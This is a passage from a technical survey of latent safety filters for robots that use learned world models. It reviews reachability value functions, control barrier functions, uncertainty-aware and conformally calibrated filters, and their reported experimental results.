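| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter reduced failures without stopping the task, whereas SQRL's results depended heavily on its threshold. However, the arm still toppled a block in one run out of five, and the fall from 18 failures to 10 is uncertain with so few runs. If the runs are independent, a 95 per cent interval for the reduction in the failure rate is about −1 to 33 percentage points.

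In the third experiment, a person remotely controlled a real robot arm to move the open bag of sweets. The filter overrode the person when they pulled the bag up sharply by its closed end, slowed sideways movements, and did not intervene when they lifted the bag by its open end.

To measure the filter's effect without a human operator, the researchers trained a deliberately poor imitation policy on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end. The bag was sealed inside during these demonstrations, so nothing fell out. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a reported fall of 63.6 per cent. Three of the four remaining failures lost a single sweet, and the other lost 24 per cent of the contents. With 15 trials, the true failure rate under the filter could be anywhere from about 8 to 55 per cent. A good imitation policy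 spilled one sweet in total over its 15 trials, both with and without the filter.

The researchers then replayed a movement known to cause a spill, using bags absent from the training data. The filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth covering the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which have stiffer bags and contents of a different weight from Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the predictor had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

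### How far the results concern self-predictive models

The car and block experiments used a recurrent state-space model, the kind of world model in Dreamer. It carries information between steps in a memory vector. The researchers trained it to reconstruct its input images through a decoder, and trained the failure classifier jointly with it. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about what an encoder retains when it learns only by predicting its own latent states.

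The sweets experiment used DINO-WM, which is closer to a self-predictive model because its predictor trains without reconstruction. But its encoder is frozen, so the prediction loss cannot change which features the encoder keeps. The experiment shows that a filter can use a predictor trained in latent space, but it did not test models such as LeWorldModel, which learn the encoder and predictor together.

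The method can use any world model whose latent states contain enough information to recognise failures and predict how they come about. A self-predictive encoder's latent states may lack that information. In the workshop example, no classifier trained afterwards could separate the failure from the harmless case.

### Why a limit on expected cost is different

Constrained reinforcement learning also combines world models with safety, but it controls a different quantity. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, assign a cost c to unsafe events and look for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

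E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b,

where b is a chosen limit. One version trains the policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. It adds the cost to the training loss with a weight that rises when the policy exceeds the limit, a technique called the Lagrangian method. Other versions plan at every step by sampling action sequences in the world model. If enough sequences satisfy the limit, the planner chooses among them by reward, and otherwise it looks for the lowest cost. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on several tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark, including tasks with only camera images.

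The machine can satisfy this limit and still leave the safe set. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run. A limit of 0.1 allows a policy that crashes immediately in one run out of ten. It also allows a policy that always crashes, provided the crash comes late enough. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 has a discounted cost of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

A policy that exactly met a limit of zero would not crash from the starting states. But Huang and colleagues note that existing Lagrangian methods often violate the constraint or cannot complete the task when the limit is close to zero.

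Another weakness of SafeDreamer's planner is that its test of whether an action sequence satisfies the cost limit leaves out failures beyond the planning horizon. The test takes the predicted cost within the horizon and scales it up to a whole episode. The car that is 8 metres from a wall at 10 m/s will crash at the twelfth update even under full braking, but a ten-step plan that brakes fully has no predicted cost. The planner could therefore drive into a doomed state without failing its own test. A version with a Lagrangian penalty adds a learned estimate of later costs when it ranks the sequences, but this is still an estimate of expected discounted cost.

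SafeDreamer's policy learns safety and one particular task together. A reachability value function instead rates each state separately and can monitor controllers that were not used to train it.

### Turning the learned value into a barrier

The original latent filter switches to its fallback policy at the last moment, which can prevent an accident but still cause the task to fail. A control barrier function would intervene earlier and more gently, and the exact V can serve as one. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) gives two reasons why the learned V works badly as a barrier function.

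The first problem is that the failure classifier learns only from labels of safe and failed, so its output is close to its maximum for nearly all safe images and drops abruptly at the failure set. The value function V then has the same jump. Suppose a barrier condition allows V to fall by at most 15 per cent per step, and an action sequence leads towards a spill. If V falls gradually, from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first step violates the condition. If V stays at 1 until it suddenly drops to −1, the filter cannot detect the danger before the last step or rank the earlier actions by risk.

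A theorem in the paper relates the steepness of V to that of the margin function. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest change in its output per unit change in its input. Write L_ℓ, L_V and L_f for the constants of the margin, the discounted value and the dynamics. If γL_f is below 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

The proof compares two nearby states under the same action. If the present margin determines the difference in value, the difference is at most L_ℓ times the distance between the states. If the future determines it, the factor multiplying the distance is at most (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V, and solving for L_V gives the second term.

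The theorem shows that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value under these conditions, but it does not show that a smooth margin is necessary. The conditions are strict. At the training value of γ = 0.995, the distance between two nearby states may grow by at most about 0.5 per cent per step. A bag slipping from a gripper breaks this limit, and the researchers acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in latent spaces. They use the theorem to motivate their method, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

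The second problem is the training data for the value function. Reinforcement learning trains it mostly on actions chosen by the fallback policy, which may never grasp the bag. But the barrier filter has to evaluate actions close to those of the task policy, which are rare in that data.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues address the first problem by penalizing the slope of the classifier that separates safe from failed latent states, which requires no new labels. They address the second by letting the task policy control about half of the imagined rollouts. The filter's training then depends on the controller it protects, so a new controller may require retraining the filter.

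At run time, the filter samples thousands of actions from the task and fallback policies, discards those that violate the barrier condition, and picks the one closest to the task policy's action. It can check 7,600 samples in about 10 milliseconds because its value network takes the action as an input, so it doesn't have to run the world model separately for each sample.

In a simulation with a car and two obstacles, the slope penalty reduced the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. The unfiltered policy avoided collisions in 41 per cent of 100 runs, while both filters with the penalty avoided them in every run. When the barrier filter intervened, it changed the steering by 1.1 on average, 45 per cent less than the switching filter's 2.0. But the penalty had made the switching filter's corrections larger. Without it, the switching filter avoided collisions in 97 per cent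 of runs with an average correction of 1.5, so the barrier filter's corrections were about 27 per cent smaller than those of the original switching filter.

The results on the real arm are clearer. The researchers trained a new task policy on both safe and unsafe ways of grasping the bag of sweets, then ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
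|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier without slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but with the first two the policy stalled instead. The barrier filter with the slope penalty redirected the imitation policy towards a safe grasp, though the policy still stalled in 60 per cent of trials from one starting position because the filter's corrections sometimes led it into situations unlike its demonstrations. Training on the task policy's actions also helped prevent spills. Without it, the barrier filter spilled in 20 per cent of trials in a separate test with a fixed unsafe movement.

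### Constraints chosen at run time

A latent filter with a fixed classifier requires solving the safety equation again whenever the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains one filter that takes the constraint as an input. The user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a certain part of a table, and the filter keeps the machine away from similar situations.

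The filter encodes the constraint image as a latent state z_c and gives each latent state z the margin −sim(z, z_c), where sim is cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Similarity between the original latent states is a poor measure of danger, so another small network first maps them to vectors that emphasise the relevant features. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, and the value function learns how far the machine can stay from it.

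A threshold then determines how similar a state must be to count as a failure. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using pairs of held-out images that a user considers equivalent failures. With 99 such pairs and an allowed error rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 90th smallest of their margins. A new failure pair drawn in the same way then has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling inside the failure set.

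This bound covers only the similarity measure. The filter applies the same threshold to the learned value function, whose errors Agrawal and colleagues assume are small. A state from which failure is unavoidable can pass the filter if its learned value is wrong, even when the classifier recognises every failure.

In the simulated car task with 50 constraint images, the adaptable filter had an F1 score of 0.971, compared with 0.980 for a latent filter trained on one fixed constraint. But it rated 8.2 per cent of unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's 4.1 per cent. Without the additional network, it rated 48 per cent of them as safe. The adaptable filter's fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 92.4 per cent of safe starting states, and the fixed filter's policy did so from 90.8 per cent.

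The researchers also tested a real robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table. They replayed 30 movements that would take the objects close to a forbidden region. With the adaptable filter, the objects came closer to the region than permitted less than 2 per cent of the time. Three fixed filters, each trained for a different forbidden region, could not represent a region that lay between two of those they were trained for.

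This flexibility requires more detailed labels. The similarity network learns from the positions of the car or the swept objects, while the original classifier needs only a yes-or-no label for each image. The method also assumes that the constraint image resembles the world model's training data.

### Watching for lost progress

A machine can also fail at its task without doing anything unsafe, for example by opening the wrong drawer. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, use a world model to detect such a loss of progress and correct it. Their monitor uses a value function from *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), which estimates how close a given policy comes to reaching its goal. In the present signs, with g equal to 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, it is

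V(x) = −(1 − γ) + γ max{g(x), V(x′)}.

This resembles the discounted reach-avoid equation without the margin ℓ. It also has no maximum over actions, because x′ is the next state under the existing policy. The value therefore falls when this policy is unlikely to succeed, even if another policy could. It can be learned from recordings of the policy's runs, each labeled only as a success or failure.

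When the value stays too low, a planner takes over. It takes a short action sequence from the task policy, generates variations of it, simulates them in the world model and selects the one with the highest sum of values. After a few of these actions, the task policy regains control. The planner only has to bring the machine to a state from which the task policy can complete the task. One planning cycle takes 108 milliseconds.

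Crosby and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated kitchen tasks with π0.5, a large model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. They varied the starting positions to make the tasks harder. Across 3,000 pairs of runs, the success rate rose from 72.6 to 81.5 per cent. The monitor intervened in 94 per cent of the runs that would have failed and in 16 per cent of those that would have succeeded. The interventions turned 369 failures into successes but caused 102 runs to fail that would have succeeded.

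On a real arm that opens a cloth lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40 per cent over 120 trials to 60 per cent over 50 trials. All 16 trials without an intervention succeeded, but only 14 of the 34 with one did. The monitor detected every failure, so recovery was the limiting factor.

The researchers also adapted the latent safety filter to this problem by making it aim to reach a goal instead of avoiding failure. On four of the tasks, the success rate was 65.2 per cent without a filter, 59.2 per cent with the adapted filter and 80.9 per cent with their own method. They suggest that the adapted fallback policy had learned to stay in states from which the goal is reachable, and gave little guidance once the robot had left them. The test did not measure how well the original filter avoids accidents.

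The progress monitor is not a safety filter. In one task, the world model wrongly predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. The planner's objective contains no failure set, so it does not separately penalize such accidents.

### Reaching and avoiding in the same latent space

Each of these methods handles either avoidance or reaching. The original latent filter, its barrier version, AnySafe and *When World Models Lie* (2026), which adapts the filter to errors in the world model, all solve the avoidance equation. The progress monitor solves only the reaching half. There seems to be no well-established published method that solves the full reach-avoid equation on a world model's latent states, and there may be no published method at all.

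Recent reach-avoid research mostly assumes an explicit state. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* computes success probabilities over a given state space, and *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) defines its target and unsafe regions as sets of system states. Like AnySafe, *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) aims to keep a system out of regions that the user specifies only at run time. But the user describes these regions by their position and size in the state space, which is impossible for a spill seen through a camera.

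In principle, a second classifier could recognise images of the target and supply the function g. For the bag of sweets, the target could be the bag standing upright on the table with the gripper open. If the robot can stay there safely, a short imagined rollout that ends in the target would be enough to show that a rescue exists. That conclusion would still depend on the world model and both classifiers being accurate. If the second classifier mistook an unsafe state for the target, the filter would accept plans that end there.

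For now, designers can combine an avoidance filter with a goal-seeking planner. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests this combination in one simulated environment with one world model. Filters that used the planner's own latent state, or one trained jointly with safety labels, refused so many safe actions that the planner stopped before reaching most goals. When the filter used a separate safety encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. That filter prevented most contacts, but more runs ended in contact with a wall than when the other filters were used.

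## What happens when the world model predicts wrongly?

A latent safety filter uses the world model to learn its value function and fallback policy, and again at run time to check proposed actions. A wrong prediction at either stage can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable. Errors arise where the training data are sparse, and they grow over long rollouts. Planners make this worse because they tend to pick actions whose outcomes the model predicts too favorably.

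### Situations missing from the data

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of the two forbidden regions. When they used the model to simulate actions that would drive the car into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe spot elsewhere. A filter trained in this model would learn that driving into the region is harmless.

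Researchers call such plausible but wrong predictions hallucinations. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that they come mainly from gaps in the data. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, together with the actions, and trained a world model with 350 million weights on 200 of the tasks. They distinguish three faults:

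- The encoder and decoder may distort the scene before any prediction takes place, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one.
- The predictor may ignore the action. Shuffling the actions reveals this fault, because the prediction error then hardly changes.
- A rollout may contain an impossible event, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

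A predictor that ignores actions is useless to a safety filter, because every action then seems equally safe.

The data were uneven, with the 20 largest tasks supplying 26 per cent of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7 per cent. Sampling all tasks at the same rate reduced hallucination. Hansen and Wang also adapted the model to unseen tasks with as few as 50 new trajectories each. They chose these by simulating candidate trajectories in the model and carrying out the one with the strongest signs of hallucination. This works in a simulator, but it would steer a physical robot toward the situations its model predicts worst.

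Three warning signs of a wrong prediction tracked the actual rollout error on 9,000 held-out sequences: how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it, how unstable the prediction is while the model computes it in stages, and how much predictions vary between random seeds. None carries over directly to a self-predictive model such as LeWorldModel, which has no decoder and outputs a single prediction in one pass.

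*MEND* (2026) studies models whose latent state is a grid of image patches. It finds that errors are local and become more concentrated as they grow. Its method therefore corrects only the suspicious patches, moving them towards values typical of valid scenes. This may not be enough for safety, because a scene in which the model has wrongly moved a car to a safe spot is also typical.

### Errors that build up over a rollout

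Each predicted latent state is the input for the next prediction, so errors carry over. Suppose the predictor multiplies an existing error by a factor a at every step and adds a new error ε. After H steps the error is

ε(1 + a + a² + … + a^(H−1)).

With a one-step error of ε = 0.01, the error after 25 steps is 0.09 for a = 0.9, 0.25 for a = 1 and 0.98 for a = 1.1. When errors grow, better one-step accuracy helps little. At a = 1.1, halving ε gives only about seven more steps before the error reaches the same size.

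You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, derive a version for latent vectors, with a matrix A in place of a. Their bound is

(‖A⁰‖ + ‖A¹‖ + … + ‖A^(H−1)‖) × (δ₀ + L r),

where δ₀ is the one-step error on familiar states, r is the greatest distance from the training data along the rollout, and L is the rate at which the error grows with that distance. The first factor can be large even if all errors eventually die out. Suppose two latent numbers each keep 0.9 of their error per step, and the second also picks up the full error of the first. An error of 0.01 in the first number then grows to almost 0.04 in the second after nine steps, before both fade.

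Latent safety filters limit the build-up of prediction errors by starting training rollouts from recorded images and predicting only one step ahead at run time. But the value function still links many predictions, because each state's value depends on the value of its predicted successor. An error anywhere in this chain can affect the result, even if every rollout is short.

### Planners that find the model's mistakes

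A planner compares many action sequences and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost. Let D(u) be the true cost of a plan u, D̂(u) its predicted cost, and g the largest difference between the two for any plan the planner considers. If the planner picks û and the best plan is u*, then

D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g.

The middle step holds because û has the lowest predicted cost. You et al. conclude that the planner's choice costs at most 2g more than the best plan.

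Even when the average error is low, g can be large. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. The model exactly predicts the costs of 999 of them, which are all at least 5. It predicts a cost of 1 for the remaining plan, but the true cost is 50. The average error is below 0.05, yet the planner picks the bad plan. You et al. call such a plan a hole. A wider search tends to find plans whose costs the model underestimates by more. If 1,000 equally good plans have independent, normally distributed errors, the plan that looks best is on average 3.2 standard deviations worse than it looks.

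Ordinary test data can miss holes entirely because they contain only actions that someone has tried. Min et al. similarly argue that a planner needs a correct ranking of the alternatives, whereas the prediction loss measures agreement with observed futures. You et al. go further and claim that the correlation between average error and success tends to zero. Their proof shows only that average error cannot bound the loss, so error and success could still be correlated. Their experiments support the claim more directly. One-step error on held-out data was almost unrelated to control success across training runs whose success rates differed by 14 percentage points, while a score computed on the states that the planner could reach did track success. They suggest collecting data on untried actions or penalising plans that stray from the data.

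A safety filter's fallback policy is subject to the same selection effect. It is trained to maximise V inside the world model, so it can learn actions that rescue the machine in the model but not in reality. In one simulated test by Seo and colleagues, adding a latent safety filter raised a task policy's failure rate from 44 to 51 per cent.

### Treating disagreement as failure

Seo and colleagues propose a filter, UNISafe, that treats unreliable predictions as failures. They train an ensemble of small networks, five in the robot tasks, to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks are trained on the same data but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to diverge elsewhere.

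Some outcomes are random even in familiar situations, so each network outputs a probability distribution. The disagreement is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is entropy, a measure of spread. As a simplified example, suppose every network predicts that a block is equally likely to fall left or right. The average distribution is then the same as each individual one, so u is zero. If some networks predict a fall to the left and others a fall to the right, the average is more spread out than any single prediction, so u is large. The measure therefore responds to missing knowledge and not to randomness as such.

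UNISafe replaces the margin in the safety equation with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. Solving the equation with this margin yields a policy that avoids unreliable predictions as well as known failures, and that keeps away from states where either has become unavoidable. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that halts the machine if even the fallback action has high disagreement.

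The ensemble takes both the state and the action as input because a hallucinated next state can look normal on its own. In a car test whose training data contained no failures, a filter built with a detector that used only latent states rated 44 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe.

A second car test used 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided danger and 50 random ones. An ordinary latent filter rated 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe. From 181 difficult but safe starting states, the ordinary filter's policy avoided the obstacle in 63 per cent of cases and UNISafe's in 82 per cent. With 500 or more random trajectories, the two monitors were equally accurate, so the ensemble helped only when data on failures were scarce.

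The researchers then used a simulated arm that must pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. They tested two task policies, one trained with Dreamer and the other a diffusion policy, which imitates demonstrations.

| Task policy | Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Dreamer | Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
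| Dreamer | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Diffusion | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Diffusion | Latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Diffusion | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

UNISafe overrode about 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for the ordinary filter. Much of its gain with the diffusion policy came from runs that neither failed nor finished.

In a Jenga experiment with a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 movements that had previously toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82 per cent of replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8 per cent with UNISafe.

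Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble is separate from the world model and may not reflect the world model's errors. The networks in the ensemble can also all make the same wrong prediction.

### How conformal calibration sets the threshold

The results depend on the threshold ε. In the car test without failure data, raising ε by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states rated as safe from 5 to 56 per cent. Seo and colleagues therefore set ε by conformal calibration.

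The method starts with n held-out examples and computes a score for each, in this case from the disagreement. It sorts the scores and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

and α is the permitted error rate. Now a new example arrives. The guarantee requires the n + 1 scores to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have appeared is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, so it falls at or below the threshold with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument works for any distribution and for any scoring rule, even a poor one.

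For Jenga, n was 30 and α was 0.1. The threshold was therefore the 28th smallest score, and the guaranteed probability is 28/31, or about 90 per cent. This is an average over every calibration set the researchers might have drawn, but the robot uses only the one they did draw. If that set contains unusually low scores, the threshold stays too low for as long as the robot uses it. The true probability varies from set to set, following a Beta(28, 3) distribution. About 41 per cent of sets give a probability below 90 per cent, and about 4 per cent give one below 80 per cent. With 1,000 examples, the probability would usually be within two percentage points of 90 per cent.

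Consecutive steps in a trajectory are similar, so their scores are not exchangeable. Seo and colleagues therefore give each trajectory a single score, which in the Jenga task is the 90th percentile of its disagreement values. Under their bound, there is at least a 90 per cent probability that disagreement stays below the threshold for at least 90 per cent of the steps in a new trajectory.

The calibration set contains only familiar trajectories, because nobody can collect a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. This bound therefore limits false alarms but not how often a dangerous prediction passes unnoticed.

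### From one decision to many

When a bound applies to each decision separately, the guarantee over a whole run weakens quickly. If each decision goes wrong with probability at most 0.02, the probability that at least one goes wrong is at most 0.02 times the number of decisions. This bound reaches 1 after 50 decisions, or 3.3 seconds at 15 decisions a second, and then rules nothing out. It holds whether or not the errors are independent. With conformal calibration they are not, because one unlucky threshold affects every decision.

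To keep the sum at 0.02 over 50 decisions, each decision needs a bound of 0.0004. The calibration set must then have at least 2,499 examples, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of examples. Another solution is to score each calibration trajectory by its worst step. One bound then covers all steps of a new trajectory, but the threshold is higher, and the new trajectory must be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories.

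The filter itself can break this condition. When it overrides an action, it steers the machine into situations that may be missing from the calibration data. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this problem with their own filter in *When World Models Lie*. Recording new trajectories with the filter switched on helps only partly, because recalibration changes the threshold. The filter then intervenes at different times, which changes the data again.

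### Adjusting the threshold during operation

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does without exchangeability. It adjusts the threshold after every step according to whether the latest score exceeded it. Cao and Bansal give the rule as

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of misses, and λ is the step size. The next threshold is set so that a fraction 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past scores fall below it. With the paper's settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which raises the threshold. Each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

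To prove that the share of misses approaches the target, add up the updates over T steps:

αₜ at the end − αₜ at the start = λ × (αT − number of misses).

The left-hand side cannot become large. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the method uses an infinite threshold, so no miss can occur and αₜ rises again. If it reaches 1, the method uses a threshold of minus infinity, so every step is a miss and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Dividing by λT shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most

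(max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT).

With the settings above this is 17/T, or 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

The result holds for every possible sequence of scores, so it remains valid when the filter intervenes. But it guarantees little about any particular moment. A rule that ignored the scores and set the threshold to infinity on four steps out of five and to minus infinity on the fifth would also miss exactly 20 per cent of the time. Even with a sensible rule, the misses could all occur in the moments before an accident.

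ACoFi, an earlier method that Cao and Bansal compare against, uses adaptive conformal inference to adjust the filter's intervention threshold. Its score is how much the learned value of an action exceeds the right-hand side of the discounted safety equation one step later. Both numbers come from the same value function, so the score can stay at zero even when that function is badly wrong.

### Measuring the error directly

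Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the observation that follows. The world model predicts a latent state ẑₜ, the encoder then computes zₜ with the help of the new image, and the error is eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recorded errors into a radius q. Before each action, the filter searches for the lowest value near the next predicted state:

V̄ = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ min{q, q_max}.

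The filter intervenes if V̄ is at or below its intervention threshold. The cap on the search radius, q_max, comes from ordinary conformal calibration on whole trajectories and keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to no real scene. At the start, when few prediction errors are available, the filter uses the full radius q_max.

The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car with a slippery patch on which it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The world model had learned from 1,500 trajectories without the patch. In the case they describe, the car hit an obstacle under the ordinary latent filter, under UNISafe and under ACoFi. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the patch than outside. Disagreement depends only on the latent state and the action, so a change in the road cannot raise it while the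 state and action still resemble the training data. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. The measured prediction error rose sharply as the car entered, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 trajectories, including 1,286 failures. With no errors added to the model's own, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. The researchers then made the predictions worse by doubling or halving the model's time step or by delaying its images by up to four steps. With these added errors, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar. The new filter also left more runs unfinished than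 before, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot whose task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The world model was trained on 350 successful throws and 150 failures. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each filter in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in all. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ordinary latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When images were delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best older one. These comparisons are rough because each condition had only 20 failed throws. With its search, the new filter takes 40 milliseconds per step,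 which fits within the robot's 67-millisecond cycle.

Cao and Bansal's theorem combines the two kinds of calibration. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the prediction error exceeds the search radius on at most a fraction

α + α_traj + 17/T

of the steps, where the last term is for the settings above. On the real robot, α was 0.2 and both α_traj and α_cal were 0.25. Over ten seconds, or 150 steps, the theorem therefore guarantees with a probability of 75 per cent that the error exceeds the radius on no more than about 56 per cent of steps. For runs of 30 steps or fewer, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

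Even a much tighter bound of this kind would not limit how often the robot fails. The search covers errors in the next state, but V is still computed as if the world model were right from then on. In the earlier example, a car 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s cannot stop in time because a wet road halves its braking. If it brakes fully, the model predicts a speed of 9.5 m/s and 2 metres of leftover room after a tenth of a second. The true speed is 9.75 m/s, so the prediction is off by about 0.25, counting metres and metres per second equally. The worst state within that distance still has about 1.5 metres of leftover room, so the filter would rate the car as safe. Later errors will lower the value further, but the car already cannot stop in time. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and claim no formal safety guarantee.

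### Training against the worst plausible prediction

A filter can allow for errors at every future step if they are part of the safety equation. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy do this by adding an opponent that alters the world model's predictions:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over u of min over f in F of E[V(z′)]}.

Here f is the probability distribution of the next latent state z′, and F contains the distributions that the opponent may choose. Each one must be close to the model's prediction in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and must rarely produce latent states unlike the training data. Conformal calibration on the worst step of each held-out trajectory sets both limits. The method is called LUCID.

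The tests used simulated cars with hidden disturbances, for which the exact safe set could be computed. In one version, the steering randomly reversed direction. In the other, random forces shifted the car's position.

| Filter | Reversed steering: unsafe, rated safe | Safe, rated unsafe | Failures | Shifted position: unsafe, rated safe | Safe, rated unsafe | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
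| Average prediction | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten samples | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

Taking the worst of ten sampled predictions already removes most of the optimism. This method's monitor misses fewer unsafe states than LUCID's but rejects more safe ones, and its fallback policy fails more often. LUCID's opponent needs its limits. Without the requirement that states resemble the training data, the opponent could produce impossible accidents, and the filter rated 38 per cent of safe states as unsafe in the first version and 76 per cent in the second.

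In a harder simulation, an arm tilts one block so that a second block slides onto a third, with random friction and weight. A Dreamer policy failed in 54 per cent of runs both without a filter and with an ordinary latent filter, but in 19 per cent with LUCID. The researchers also replayed 100 successful human-controlled runs under 20 combinations of friction and other physical properties. LUCID prevented failure under all 20 combinations in 77 of the runs, and the ordinary filter did so in 11. But the task succeeded in only 34 per cent of replays with LUCID, about the same as without a filter, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks.

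Seo and Bajcsy report that LUCID cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent on a real robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. They changed the friction by covering the spatula with different kinds of tape.

LUCID suits different errors from Cao and Bansal's filter. LUCID accounts for variation that the world model has learned to represent, such as a slippery spatula in some of the training data, and can act before any error appears. It cannot account for outcomes the model has never learned, and its limits stay fixed during operation. Cao and Bansal's filter can respond to an unfamiliar change, but only after a prediction has gone wrong. The two groups used different tasks, so their failure rates do not show which filter is safer.

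Training the opponent in LUCID pushes predictions away from the calibration data, and Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that this may weaken its calibration's coverage guarantee. LUCID also needs a world model that outputs an explicit probability distribution, so it does not apply directly to LeWorldModel. Measuring the prediction error requires only an encoder and a predictor, which every self-predictive model has, but it cannot detect errors in anything the encoder discards.

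## Can a world model predict well and still omit what safety depends on?

A world model's prediction error measures only how well it predicts the information the encoder keeps. The encoder can avoid total collapse and allow perfect predictions but still omit the one quantity that determines whether the machine is about to fail, a problem called *selective collapse*.

### A hidden quantity that grows

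As a simplified example, a cart balances a pole. The pole leans to the left by an amount p, and the cart moves to the right at speed q. The action u is a push to the right, which increases both. Without a push, the lean grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step and friction halves the speed:

p′ = 1.2p + u and q′ = 0.5q + u.

Suppose the encoder reduces each camera image to a single number, z = q, which omits the lean. The predictor z′ = 0.5z + u is still exact over any number of steps. With no control input (u = 0), z falls to about a millionth of its starting value in 20 steps, as if the cart were coming to rest. Over the same 20 steps, the lean grows by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so a lean of 0.01 becomes 0.38.

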